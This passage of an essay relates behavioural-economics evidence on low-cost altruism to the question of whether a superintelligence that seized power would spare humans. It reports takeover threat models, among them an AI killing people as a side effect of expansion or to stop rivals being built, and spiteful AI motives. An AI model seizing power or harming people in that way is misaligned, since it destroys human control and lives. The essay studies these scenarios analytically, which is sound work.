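# How much weakly prosocial agents give when helping or harming is nearly costless, and whether a superintelligence with slight care for humans would spare them

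## What is a weakly prosocial agent, and why does its behavior at low cost matter?

A weakly prosocial agent cares slightly about the welfare of others and will give up only a little to help them. An example is a person who would hold a door for a stranger but would not give that stranger a month's wages. Economists have long studied such people in the laboratory, mostly to learn how far behavior departs from self-interest. The same question now comes up in a dispute about whether advanced artificial intelligence would kill everyone.

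The dispute concerns superintelligence, which The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes as AI that is "smarter than humans at everything". That article reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI companies are trying to build such a system and that success would end life on Earth. But if a superintelligence had already taken over, it would need very few of its resources to leave humans alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the share at probably well under a billionth of what the AI would eventually command. If sparing people takes so little, slight care for them might be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks it may well be, while Soares doubts that an AI would care about people in the way that counts.

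Greenblatt uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them, with no other human group controlling them. Power that an AI gains through deals with humans doesn't count if it mostly honors those deals. Given a takeover, Greenblatt guesses that about half of living people would die and that literal extinction is about 25% likely. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the book's online supplement *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, accept that survival is possible but consider death overwhelmingly more likely. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because humans would fight back. These are all guesses, and Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort. Much of the disagreement depends on how an agent with a little concern for others behaves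 when acting on that concern requires giving up almost nothing, and there is evidence of how people behave in that situation.

### Altruism, indifference and spite

Economists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that the agent picks the outcome with the highest one. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, brought other people into that rule in about the simplest way possible. With two people, and leaving out a refinement that comes up below, the formula is:

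utility = own payoff + *a* × the other person's payoff

The weight *a* lies between −1 and 1, so nobody cares more about helping or harming a stranger than about helping themselves. An agent with a positive weight is altruistic, one with a negative weight is spiteful, and one with a weight of zero is indifferent to the other person (Levine calls this "selfish").

Suppose an agent can pay a fee to either add $10 to a stranger's money or destroy $10 of it. If the agent's weight on the stranger's money is 0.05, the stranger's extra $10 is worth 50 cents to it, so it will pay up to 50 cents to add the money. With a weight of 0.5, it would pay up to $5. With a weight of −0.05, it would pay up to 50 cents to destroy $10 of the stranger's money.

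| Fee for changing the stranger's money by $10 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0 | Weight −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | does nothing | does nothing | does nothing | does nothing |
| $1 | helps | does nothing | does nothing | does nothing |
| 10 cents | helps | helps | does nothing | harms |

At a fee of $10, these four agents would all behave the same way. At 10 cents, the agents with weights of 0.5 and 0.05 still behave alike, despite the tenfold difference. But the agent with a weight of 0.05 gives and the one with a weight of −0.05 destroys, even though their weights are much closer together.

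In general, an agent helps when the weight it puts on the other's welfare is greater than what it loses for each unit the recipient gains. It harms when that weight is negative and larger in size than what it loses for each unit the victim loses. Between those two thresholds it does nothing. As both losses fall toward zero, this range shrinks toward a weight of exactly zero, so the sign of the weight determines whether the agent helps or harms, and its size hardly matters. Slight kindness and slight spite therefore both become important when the agent loses little by acting.

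Observed behavior at least leans this way. The abstract of a research project on altruism and spite, listed in the grant database Grantome, reports that both became more common as their cost fell. Sociologists' related low-cost hypothesis holds that attitudes shape behavior mainly where acting on them takes little money or effort. Diekmann and Preisendörfer (2003), in *Green and Greenback*, tested this on a random sample of 2,307 people in Germany and found that concern for the environment was associated with environmental behavior mainly where the behavior cost little. They used a survey and did not vary the costs themselves, so their result is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

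In the table, the stranger is unharmed if the agent does nothing. But a superintelligence that expands its industry as fast as it can would kill people as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and material, as Redwood Research's notes describe. It would have to give something up to avoid this. An indifferent superintelligence wouldn't, so people would die as they would under a spiteful one. They would survive only if it cared enough to give up a little for them.

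A spiteful agent would sacrifice something of its own to leave others worse off than an indifferent agent would. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite in AI systems as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This includes vengefulness and a wish to harm one particular group, but not punishment meant purely to deter future offenders. It also covers agents that are kind to most people and cruel to a few, which Levine's formula misses because a single number cannot describe them. Macé and colleagues point out that a spiteful agent minds conflict less, because it counts the other side's losses as a partial gain.

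Levine chose a linear formula because the sums in experiments are trivial, and warned that it would be unsuitable for large stakes. This limit matters for a superintelligence because the formula ignores changes in marginal value, the value of one more unit. For most people, the marginal value of money falls as they grow richer. If the same were true of an AI with a galaxy's worth of resources, it would care very little about the last billionth. If it instead valued every additional star as much as the first, the last billionth would be worth a billionth of everything it had. The weight also depends on the units of measurement. Dollars work as a common unit for two students in a laboratory, but it is much less clear what unit could compare eight billion human lives with a machine's plans for the galaxy.

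Nor is the weight a fixed trait, as the ultimatum game shows. One player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. A player who turns down $3 gives up $3 to destroy the proposer's $7, a price of about 43 cents per dollar of harm. On the simple formula only someone with a weight below −0.43 would do that, yet rejections of offers this size are common. If so many people were that spiteful, the proposers, who come from the same population, ought to demand far more than they do. Levine's solution was the refinement mentioned above, in which the weight depends partly on what the agent believes about the other person:

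weight on the other = (*a* + *λ* × the other's believed *a*) / (1 + *λ*)

Here *λ*, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much the other person's character matters. If *λ* is 0.5, a mild altruist with an *a* of 0.2 who faces someone with a believed *a* of −0.6 puts a weight of about −0.07 on that person's payoff. Because the weight is negative, someone who is mildly kind to people in general would pay a little to hurt an opponent who seems hostile. Levine found that a *λ* of zero does not fit the ultimatum results.

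### The dictator game

In the ultimatum game, a generous offer may come from kindness or from fear of rejection. The dictator game removes that fear. One person receives a sum of money and decides how much to share with another, who cannot refuse or retaliate, so a purely selfish dictator would keep everything.

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games, which pooled 131 papers, found that dictators gave away about 28% of the stake on average. About 64% of them gave something. These figures are the usual baseline for human generosity toward a stranger in the laboratory.

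The average varies a good deal with circumstances. In Engel's analysis, other things equal, dictators who had earned their stake gave about 17 percentage points less, and recipients who seemed deserving got about 9 points more. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, Zhang and Ortmann re-examined the meta-analysis in 2014 and judged it robust with one important exception. Some versions of the game let the dictator take money from the recipient as well as give it. Engel had found that this option made no significant difference, but Zhang and Ortmann found that it did.

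Each dollar the recipient gains in the standard game costs the dictator a dollar, and this price is the game's most important feature for the question of low-cost kindness. At that price, shown in the top row of the table, Levine's formula predicts that nobody gives anything, because it assumes that people always value a stranger's dollar less than their own. Nearly two thirds of dictators give something anyway. Falling marginal value can hardly explain this when the sum is $10, so people must also be responding to something like a sense of fair division or a wish not to look greedy. Economists often replace the linear formula with CES utility, a curved formula that can represent a preference for equal shares.

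Of the 36% who give nothing, some may place no weight on the recipient's welfare, some may be mildly spiteful, and others may care slightly, but far too little to justify a one-for-one sacrifice. All of them keep the money at a price of one, so only a lower price would distinguish the weakly prosocial people from the indifferent ones. The 28% average is therefore a poor guide to what people would do for a stranger at a thousandth of the price, let alone a billionth.

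### What the argument for survival needs

The hopeful argument about superintelligence can sound like a single step from "cheap" to "spared". It in fact needs four conditions to hold together.

1. The AI cares slightly. Somewhere among its preferences there is a positive weight on human survival, or on people getting what they want. Greenblatt adds that payment from outside could stand in for care, if other powerful beings wanted humans alive and the AI traded with them.

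2. The care is enough to pay the cost. If keeping people alive is worth a trillionth of the AI's resources to it and the price is a billionth, people die. The price can also be higher than it looks. Redwood Research's notes give the example of an AI so impatient that a month's delay costs it, by its own lights, much more than one part in a million. They also describe rival AIs in an industrial race, where any one that slowed down to protect people would lose a substantial share of its resources.

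3. The care is for the people who actually exist. Yudkowsky and Soares press this point in another part of the book's supplement, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, where they argue that an AI must care about people "in precisely the right way". An AI with a fondness for something like humanity might keep a version that it had edited to suit its tastes.

4. Nothing overrides the care. An AI could prefer, mildly and sincerely, that people live, and still kill a great many of them because doing so made its takeover safer. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives a related motive: humans who have built one superintelligence might build another, and the first would have reason to prevent it.

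An increase in care affects the four conditions differently. An AI that cares more would give up more to spare humans, and a great deal of care would also help outweigh motives that might otherwise override it. Greenblatt thinks extremely small motivations to spare humans would do little to reduce deaths from the takeover itself, while large ones could greatly reduce them. But more care of the wrong kind doesn't help the people it leaves out, and might be worse for them than indifference if it gave the AI a reason to remake them.

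Because all four have to hold, moderate confidence in each gives less confidence in the whole. For example, if each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold about 41% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, since an AI whose makers had managed to instill some care might well have care of roughly the right kind. Even if this argument fails, humans might still survive, because an AI might have no interest in rapid expansion, or might care about people a great deal despite having seized power.

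Being spared also guarantees little beyond survival. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very slight motivation to spare people might keep them alive in a shelter while it destroyed the biosphere, and that humanity would have lost control of its future in any case.

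## How does giving change when it becomes cheaper?

In the ordinary dictator game, each extra dollar for the recipient costs the dictator a dollar. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied that price, and most later experiments build on their design. They gave 176 economics students a series of budgets in tokens to divide with an anonymous classmate. On one budget, a token was worth 10 cents to a student who kept it and 30 cents to the classmate if the student passed it on, so giving the classmate a dollar cost the student about 33 cents. On other budgets, tokens were worth more to the student than to the classmate, so giving a dollar cost more than a dollar.

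Students in the first four sessions each divided eight budgets, at prices from 0.33 to 3. The 34 students in a fifth session each divided eleven, at prices from 0.25 to 4. The experimenters then picked one of each student's decisions at random and paid it out.

Students passed an average of 3.4 out of 40 tokens at a price of 4, and 14.8 out of 40 at a price of 0.25. At a price of 1, they gave away 23% of the budget, much like dictators in earlier experiments. Because the budgets differed in size, the table below shows what happened, on average, to each $10 that the giver could have kept.

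| Price of giving | Giver gives up | Recipient gains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.85 | $0.21 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $0.67 |
| 2 | $2.09 | $1.04 |
| 1 | $2.30 | $2.30 |
| 0.5 | $3.12 | $6.24 |
| 0.33 | $3.20 | $9.60 |
| 0.25 | $3.70 | $14.80 |

From the top row to the bottom, the giver's sacrifice grows a little more than fourfold and the recipient's gain about seventyfold. Most of the increase in the recipient's gain comes from the lower price, since a given sacrifice buys 16 times as much at a price of 0.25 as at a price of 4. Only the 34 students in the last session faced the prices in the top and bottom rows. Between prices of 3 and 0.33, which everyone faced, the sacrifice rose by only 60%.

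### Different people respond in opposite directions

Forty of the students (22.7%) kept everything on every budget. Another 25 (14.2%) always left both people with the same amount of money, which economists call a Leontief preference. Eleven (6.2%) maximized the total by giving every token to whichever person it was worth more to, including themselves. The remaining 57% came close to one of these patterns but didn't match it exactly. When Andreoni and Miller assigned each of them to the nearest pattern, about 47% of all the students counted as selfish, 30% as equal splitters and 22% as total maximizers.

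An equal splitter spends less on the recipient as giving gets cheaper, because equality takes less money to achieve. At a price of *p* per dollar received, equalizing payoffs takes *p*/(1 + *p*) of the budget, which is half at a price of 1 and a fifth at a price of 0.25. With $10 to divide, the recipient still gains from the lower price, since both people end up with $8 instead of $5. A total maximizer gives nothing when the price is above 1 and spends the whole budget on the recipient when it is below 1.

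The average response therefore depends on who takes part. Xue and Ohtsubo (2020), in *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game*, repeated the experiment with two groups of Japanese students and classified 73% of the first group and 50% of the second as equal splitters. Students in the first group passed 53% of their tokens at a price of 4 and 32% at a price of 0.25, the reverse of the American pattern. Their recipients still got more when giving was cheap, about 101 yen against 43. The second group played for larger sums and showed both tendencies. So a lower price didn't reliably make people give up more of their tokens, but it left recipients better off in every one of these groups.

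Andreoni and Miller also tested whether generous choices came from stable preferences or from confusion. They checked the choices against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Suppose a person's choices imply, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that they like outcome A at least as much as outcome B. They violate GARP if they choose B when they could have had A with money left over.

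For example, a student might have 60 tokens, each worth one point to either person, and keep 20 and pass 40 to a classmate. The student could have kept 36 and passed 12, with tokens to spare, but evidently liked that less. On another budget, the same student has 40 tokens, each worth one point if kept and three if passed, and keeps 36 and passes 4, which gives the classmate 12 points. This time the student could have reached 20 points for themselves and 40 for the classmate, again with tokens to spare. No fixed preference could produce both choices.

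Only 18 of the 176 students contradicted themselves in this way, and only three did so by more than a small margin. The students were not choosing at random, because when Andreoni and Miller simulated people who did, 78% contradicted themselves when given eight budgets and 95% when given eleven. But consistent choices don't prove that the students were weighing anyone's welfare. Xue and Ohtsubo point out that a simple habit like "split it equally" would also produce consistent choices.

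### What the fitted formula implies at a billionth

Because the choices were so consistent, Andreoni and Miller could summarize them with a utility function. They used CES utility, which stands for constant elasticity of substitution:

U = [*a* × *s*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *o*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *s* is the giver's own payoff and *o* is the other person's. The parameter *a*, between 0 and 1, measures selfishness (Levine used the same letter for the weight on the other person). The parameter *ρ*, at most 1, measures how readily one payoff can substitute for the other. When *ρ* is 1, the formula is a weighted sum, the same as Levine's linear formula with a weight of (1 − *a*)/*a* on the other person. As *ρ* falls toward minus infinity, only the smaller payoff matters, so the giver splits equally.

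A giver with *m* dollars to divide chooses *s* and *o* so that *s* + *p* × *o* = *m*, where *p* is the price of giving. At the best split, the last cent adds the same amount of utility whichever person it goes to. Working this through gives the demand function, which states how much the giver keeps:

*s* = *m* × *A* / (*p*^*r* + *A*)

where *A* = [*a*/(1 − *a*)]^(1/(1 − *ρ*)) and *r* = −*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*).

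The giver spends the rest, a share of *p*^*r*/(*p*^*r* + *A*), on the other person, who receives that amount divided by *p*. At a price of 1, *p*^*r* is also 1, so *A* is the number of dollars the giver keeps for each dollar given. If *r* is negative, the giver spends a larger share on the other person as the price falls, and if it is positive, a smaller share.

Andreoni and Miller estimated *A* and *r* for the students whose choices were close to a pattern but didn't match it. For the nearly selfish group, *A* was 20.183 and *r* was −1.636. For the group that nearly split equally, *A* was 1.602 and *r* was 0.259.

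With $100 to divide at a price of 1, a nearly selfish giver spends 1/21.183 of the money on giving, or $4.72. At a price of 0.01, *p*^*r* is about 1,871, so the giver spends 1,871/1,891 of the money, or $98.93. For a near-equal splitter, the same price drop instead lowers *p*^*r* from 1 to about 0.30, and spending falls from $38.43 to $15.92. The last row of the table shows the same calculation at a price of one billionth.

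| Price of giving | Nearly selfish giver spends | Recipient gets | Near-equal splitter spends | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.72 | $4.72 | $38.43 | $38.43 |
| 0.01 | $98.93 | $9,893 | $15.92 | $1,592 |
| One billionth | almost all $100 | about $100 billion | $0.29 | about $290 million |

At a price of one billionth, the formula predicts that the nearly selfish giver keeps less than a billionth of a cent. That is bizarre, because these are the stingiest people to whom Andreoni and Miller fitted it. The prediction follows from their positive *ρ*, which means they treat their own payoff and the recipient's as fairly good substitutes, so at a good enough exchange rate they would give up nearly all their own money to increase someone else's. The near-equal splitter spends a shrinking share on giving as the price falls, but each tenfold fall eventually multiplies what the recipient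 gets by about 5.5.

Taken at face value, this would be very good for anyone who depends on a weakly prosocial agent. Even the giver whose spending shrinks toward nothing spends 0.3% of the budget, which is millions of times more than a billionth of it.

### Why the extrapolation can't be trusted

The formula works well within the range of prices that Andreoni and Miller tested. Their combined predictions for all their types roughly matched several other dictator experiments and came close to the first-round contributions in games where small groups pay into a common fund. But the highest price they tested was 16 times the lowest, and the lowest was 250 million times higher than a price of one billionth.

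When extrapolating this far, differences in *r* too small to notice in the laboratory can greatly change the predicted giving. Suppose two people both split $100 evenly at a price of 1, but one has an *r* of −0.1 and the other an *r* of 0.1. At a price of 0.25, they spend about $53 and $47 on the other person, which an experimenter would struggle to tell apart. At a price of one billionth, they spend about $89 and $11. The estimate for the near-equal splitters is also sensitive to *r*. With *A* held fixed, moving *r* by two standard errors in either direction gives a range of about 0.02% to 4% of the budget spent at a price of one billionth.

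*Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) found many people on both sides of this line. The researchers had 76 Berkeley undergraduates each make 50 choices by clicking on a graph, which gave them enough data to fit the formula to each person separately. Twenty students were perfectly selfish. After excluding them and the most inconsistent students, the researchers estimated preferences for the remaining 45. Of these, 24 spent a larger share on the other person as giving got cheaper, and 16 spent a smaller share. The other five had a *ρ* of about zero and spent much the same share whatever the price. Contradictions are also much harder to avoid over 50 choices, and the only eight students with perfectly consistent records always kept everything. Most of the others came close to consistency, so the formula summarizes their somewhat noisy choices reasonably well.

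More seriously, the formula assumes much of what we want to find out. Whenever *a* and *ρ* are both below 1, it assigns infinite value to the first cent given to a person who has nothing, so the giver must give something at every price, however high. For the strictly selfish students, *a* equals 1, so they never give at any price. Neither case describes someone who gives nothing at a price of 0.25 but would give at 0.001.

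Such people probably exist, and an experiment like this one would count them as selfish. The agent from the previous section who put a weight of 0.05 on a stranger's money would have kept every token on all eleven budgets. Andreoni and Miller concede in a footnote that a student they call perfectly selfish might respond to a wider range of prices, which could weaken their predictions outside the range they tested. Their 22.7% is therefore an upper limit on the share of their students who were truly indifferent. The real figure could be much lower, but we can't tell from their data. This uncertainty matters more for the survival argument than the exact shape of the curve.

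Some of the giving may also have had little to do with the recipient. Andreoni and Miller left out two dictator experiments that used a "double-blind" procedure, meant to keep even the experimenters from knowing who gave what. Dictators in those experiments gave 9.2% and 15% on average, compared with 23% in Andreoni and Miller's own experiment. If people give partly to look decent, a formula fitted to their choices will overstate their concern for the recipient.

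There is some evidence on giving at lower prices, but not very low ones. In *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016) had 80 people divide 41 budgets at prices between 0.1 and 10. Sixty-five contradicted themselves at least once. For each choice that caused a contradiction, the researchers calculated the price that would have made it consistent with the person's other choices. These adjusted prices tended to be closer to 1 than the real ones, as if people had treated very cheap giving as less cheap than it was and very expensive giving as less expensive. The researchers call this price insensitivity.

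Engle-Warnick and Mishagina measured the distortion by fitting a straight line between the logarithms of the real and adjusted prices. The slope was 0.88, where 1 would mean no distortion. This is a small distortion, in which people treated a price of 0.1 roughly as if it were 0.13. Individuals varied a lot, and one had a slope of only 0.35. If a distortion that strong held at much lower prices, a price of one billionth would have about the effect of a price of one thousandth. The researchers inferred the distortion only from contradictory choices, and they accept that unstable preferences or a habit of comparing each price with a reference point might explain the pattern instead. Still, the pattern is a reason to expect a weaker response to an extremely low price than the smooth curve implies.

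### Matching gifts

When a wealthy supporter offers to match other people's donations to a charity, the price of giving falls. With a 1:1 match, a $1 donation brings the charity $2, so each dollar the charity receives costs the donor 50 cents. With a 3:1 match, it costs 25 cents, the lowest price that Andreoni and Miller's students faced.

In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) tested matches of different sizes on 50,083 people who had donated to a liberal American nonprofit. In August 2005 the organization mailed them all a fundraising letter. A randomly chosen third of the letters mentioned no match, and the rest offered a match of 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1.

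| Offer | Price of giving | People who gave | Donated per letter | Charity received per letter, with match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.00 | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 2.1% | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| 2:1 | 0.33 | 2.3% | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| 3:1 | 0.25 | 2.3% | $0.94 | $3.75 |

Offering a match raised donations per letter by 19% and the chance of donating by 22%. The 2:1 figure looks slightly higher, but the differences among the three match ratios were not statistically significant. Donors in this experiment seem to have responded to whether a match was offered and hardly at all to how generous it was.

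Karlan and List discuss several possible reasons. A match may signal that the charity is credible or that now is an important time to give, and a 1:1 match could do this as well as a 3:1 match. People may also give for the satisfaction of giving, which economists call warm glow. A donor who wants the satisfaction of giving $50 has no reason to care whether the $50 becomes $100 or $200. Other recipients may have thought the match was a trick and assumed that the wealthy supporter would pay regardless.

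The warm-glow explanation is a problem for the idea that low prices bring out slight kindness. An agent that values the recipient's welfare should be more willing to give as each unit of that welfare gets cheaper, but one that values the act of giving may not respond to the price. Nearly 98% of these past donors also gave nothing when a dollar for a cause they had once supported cost them 25 cents. That is weak evidence of indifference, since the organization asked for money eight to ten times a year and many people probably never read the letter. Reading a letter and writing a check also take effort, so helping was harder than the match made it look.

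Even offering a match does not always increase giving. In *Small matches and charitable giving*, Karlan, List and Shafir (2011) sent two mailings to nearly 20,000 earlier donors and found only weak evidence that matches worked. Across the whole sample, the match increased giving only after its deadline had passed, when the price of giving had returned to normal. Active supporters tended to respond well, while lapsed donors either ignored the offer or gave less.

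Economists compare these experiments using the price elasticity of giving, the percentage change in giving for each 1% change in price. It is normally negative, since people give more when the price falls. Epperson and Reif (2019) explain in *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions* why −1 is a useful dividing line when giving is measured as the money a charity receives, including the match. If the elasticity is between −1 and 0, a lower price leads donors to contribute less of their own money, and the match makes up the difference.

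*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) pooled 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers, some using matches and some using rebates, which refund part of a donation. The average elasticity was −1.75 for what charities received. For what donors paid out of pocket, it was −0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The large price changes in many of the experiments may help explain the gap between these figures. Where a paper reported no elasticity, Clochard and colleagues divided the percentage change in donations by the percentage change in price. By that method, if the price halves and donors pay the same amount as before, charities receive twice as much and the elasticity is −2.

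Correcting for publication bias shrank the estimate for receipts to −1.12 and made the one for donors' own payments slightly positive, at 0.22. Results also varied widely across experiments. On average, though, people seem to set aside a fairly fixed sum for charity and let the price determine how much good it does, so a recipient who can count on some fixed sum gets much more from it as the price falls.

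Giving also depends on how an offer presents the price. A donor who gives $50 with a 1:1 match and a donor who gives $100 with a 50% rebate both pay $50 and deliver $100, so economic theory treats the two offers as the same. Clochard and colleagues found an elasticity of −2.44 for matches and only −0.73 for rebates. The gap was smaller outside the laboratory but did not disappear. People who choose a round figure and stick to it would produce a gap like this, since a $50 gift delivers $100 under a match but only $50 under a rebate.

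### Tax deductions

Governments lower the price of giving for millions of people by letting them deduct donations from their taxable income. Someone who pays 24% tax on their last dollar of income saves 24 cents for each deductible dollar they give, so their price of giving a dollar is 76 cents. In the United States, most of this benefit has gone to people who itemize, which means they list their deductions individually instead of taking a standard amount.

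The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 raised the price of giving for many Americans at once. Han, Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2024), in *Tax Incentives for Charitable Giving*, report that it removed the federal incentive to give for roughly 20% of income-tax payers, and estimate that it reduced donations by about $20 billion a year. After adjusting for people who gave early to beat the change, they put the lasting price elasticity, ignoring its minus sign, at 0.6 for the average donor and over 2 for the people they expected to be most responsive. At 0.6, a 10% fall in price would raise donations by about 6%, so the average donor would give more but pay less after tax savings.

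In *Tax Prices and Charitable Giving*, Meer and Priday found a similar spread in American household survey data from 2001 to 2017. Households that itemized every year were less sensitive to the tax price than those that itemized only in some years. These results involve real money in ordinary life, so they are a useful check on experiments with students. But federal income tax never lowers the price very far, since even at the top rate of 37%, the donor still pays 63 cents of each dollar.

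Another change took effect in 2026, under a US tax law passed in July 2025. The law extends a deduction to people who don't itemize, which should increase the number of households that give. But it also stops companies and itemizers from deducting the first part of their donations, and Indiana University's Lilly Family School of Philanthropy expects the losses from limits like these to outweigh what the new givers add. According to LexBlog, the school estimated in March 2026 that the law would reduce American giving by about $5.69 billion a year.

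## Do people give more, or a larger share, as they grow richer?

Helping can be a small sacrifice because it takes few resources or because the giver is rich. The argument about superintelligence depends mostly on the AI being rich, since giving up a planet's worth of resources is a small sacrifice only for something that owns far more.

Discussions of whether rich people are generous often confuse the amount they give, the share of a windfall they give, and the share of their wealth they give. Suppose a woman with $50,000 in savings wins $100 and gives away $30. Years later, when she has $5 million, she wins $1,000 and gives away $200. Her gift is larger, but it has fallen from 30% of the windfall to 20%, and from 0.06% of her wealth to 0.004%. Someone who needs a fixed sum from her has reason to care only about the amount. So if keeping humanity alive takes a roughly fixed quantity of resources,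 a falling share would do no harm as long as the amount stayed large enough.

### Larger windfalls

Most of the experimental evidence comes from raising the stake in dictator games. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) pooled 31 comparisons of smaller and larger stakes, covering 3,233 people and using only real money. In the 18 dictator comparisons, people offered a smaller share of larger stakes, but only by about 0.14 standard deviations. If shares have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, as they did in one large German experiment, that is a drop of about 2 points. In ultimatum games, where a stingy offer risks rejection, the size of the stake made almost no difference.

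However, the stakes were mostly modest. In the median dictator study, the high stake was worth $20, 4.5 times the low one. The effect seemed to grow as the gap between stakes widened, and Larney and colleagues' fitted line predicts that the share given drops by 0.44 standard deviations when one stake is 100 times the other. Only two of the dictator comparisons covered a gap that large. Both came from an experiment in Bangladesh whose high stake was worth about 100 days' wages, and each involved 45 people. The share fell by 1.1 standard deviations in the ordinary version of the game, but didn't fall in a version that presented the choice as taking money from the other person.

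The share given did not drop in the German experiment either. In *High Incentives without High Cost*, Hopp had 708 adults with low household incomes divide either €10 or €100, and they gave away about 40% in both cases. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* (Novakova and Flegr, 2013) covered a much wider range of stakes, but the 524 Czech students who took part only imagined the money. As the stake rose from about $1 to about $10,000, their average offer fell only from 28.3% to 23.3%.

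*Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024) reports that 1,195 people gave about the same on average whether the £1 they were dividing was real or hypothetical. But giving away hypothetical money takes no sacrifice and giving away part of a real £1 takes hardly any, so this doesn't tell us much about how people would divide a real $10,000.

*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with larger stakes. Spanish students could win a cash prize in a lottery and had to decide beforehand what fraction of it would go to charity. Each student made this decision for only one prize.

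| Prize | Average gift | Share of prize | Students who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | €2.40 | 48% | 21% |
| €100 | €26.19 | 26% | 35% |
| €1,000 | €219.88 | 22% | 18% |

The largest prize was 200 times the smallest, but the average gift grew only about 92-fold. Much of the fall in the share given came from fewer students pledging the whole prize. Many did so at €5, but only 2% did at €1,000, which was about a month's income for a young adult in Spain. Outright selfishness was no more common at €1,000 than at €5. The €100 group is harder to compare with the others because it took part online during the first week of Spain's Covid lockdown.

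The students didn't know their chances of winning. Anyone who thought a win unlikely could pledge generously and not really expect to pay, so the €1,000 figure may overstate what they would have given from money in hand.

*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* reports another experiment, in which the money was certain. Two wealthy donors gave 200 adults in seven countries $10,000 each, with almost no conditions. On average, the recipients spent over $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 donated to charity. According to Big Think, the gift raised incomes by about 10% for participants in rich countries and 125% for those in poor ones. The two groups spent similar amounts on others, though participants in rich countries donated more to charity.

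The larger figure is a poor guide to how people treat strangers, because spending that benefits others can include a lot of money that people would spend on their families anyway. The donations, about 17% of the money, are closer to what a dictator game measures.

The experiment also had problems with selection and publicity. All the participants had agreed to join an unusual study, and presumably all used Twitter, since the researchers asked half of them to post about their spending there and the rest to keep it private. Both groups were about equally generous, which suggests that people weren't mainly performing for their followers. But even the private group knew that researchers were studying how they used a gift from generous strangers, and they may have felt they ought to pass some of it on.

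People also seem to judge a sacrifice by comparing it with other sums in view. *Split or Steal* (2012) analyzes the final round of the television show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants secretly choose whether to share a pot of money, averaging over $20,000, or try to take it all. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often over "big peanuts", the researchers' term for sums that would normally matter to them but looked tiny in the context of the show. If the same holds outside the show, a rich giver might readily give up a sum that a poorer one would try to keep.

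### People who are already rich

Winning €1,000 does not make a student rich. To find out how rich people behave, Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy ran dictator games with more than 600 Dutch millionaires, all clients of one private bank. Each had €100 to divide. Maastricht University's *Millionaires are happy to give* reports that they gave an average of €71.40 to recipients with low incomes, and that 45.6% of them gave everything. In ordinary dictator games, about 5% of people give everything.

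When the recipient was another millionaire, the average gift fell from €71.40 to €49.61, which suggests that the recipient's need mattered to the givers. Most dictator games pair people of similar means, so the smaller gift is the fairer one to compare with the usual 28%. It is still a much larger share than most people give. But even €71.40 is less than 0.01% of a million euros, so the millionaires' generosity with the windfall is weak evidence of how much of their fortunes they would give away.

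Millionaires differ from other people in many ways besides wealth. *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts* describes an experiment that isolated the effect of wealth by assigning each player 19 cents, 75 cents or $3. Players then divided another dollar, and gave away more of it when they were richer or the recipient was poorer. This supports the idea that wealth itself makes people more willing to give, although the sums were tiny and the players may just have been evening out their totals.

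### Kinder, or less in need of the money?

A rich person might give more because they care more about others or because they miss the money less. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, tried to separate these explanations using subjects who didn't know they were in an experiment. In a Dutch city, the researchers deliberately misdelivered letters to 180 rich households, with an average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor ones, with about €27,000.

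Each letter was a card from a grandfather to his grandson Joost, in an envelope thin enough to show what was inside. Half the envelopes held a €5 or €20 note. The others held a bank-transfer card for the same amounts, which only Joost could use. A household that kept the transfer card gained only the few minutes it would have taken to repost the letter.

| Contents | Rich households that returned it | Poor households that returned it |
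|---|---|---|
| Cash | 77% | 28% |
| Transfer card | 86% | 48% |

The rich returned more letters than the poor even when the envelope held nothing worth keeping. The gap was smaller than when it held a banknote but still large, so having less use for the money doesn't fully explain why the rich returned more. Poverty may also leave people with less time and attention for reposting a letter. Poor households became less likely to return transfer cards as the weeks passed after payday, while rich households showed no such decline.

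An earlier version of the study, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017), in *Are the rich more selfish than the poor*, used this pattern to estimate how much each group cared. In the researchers' model, a household returns a transfer card if

altruism > pressure × (weeks since payday + 1)

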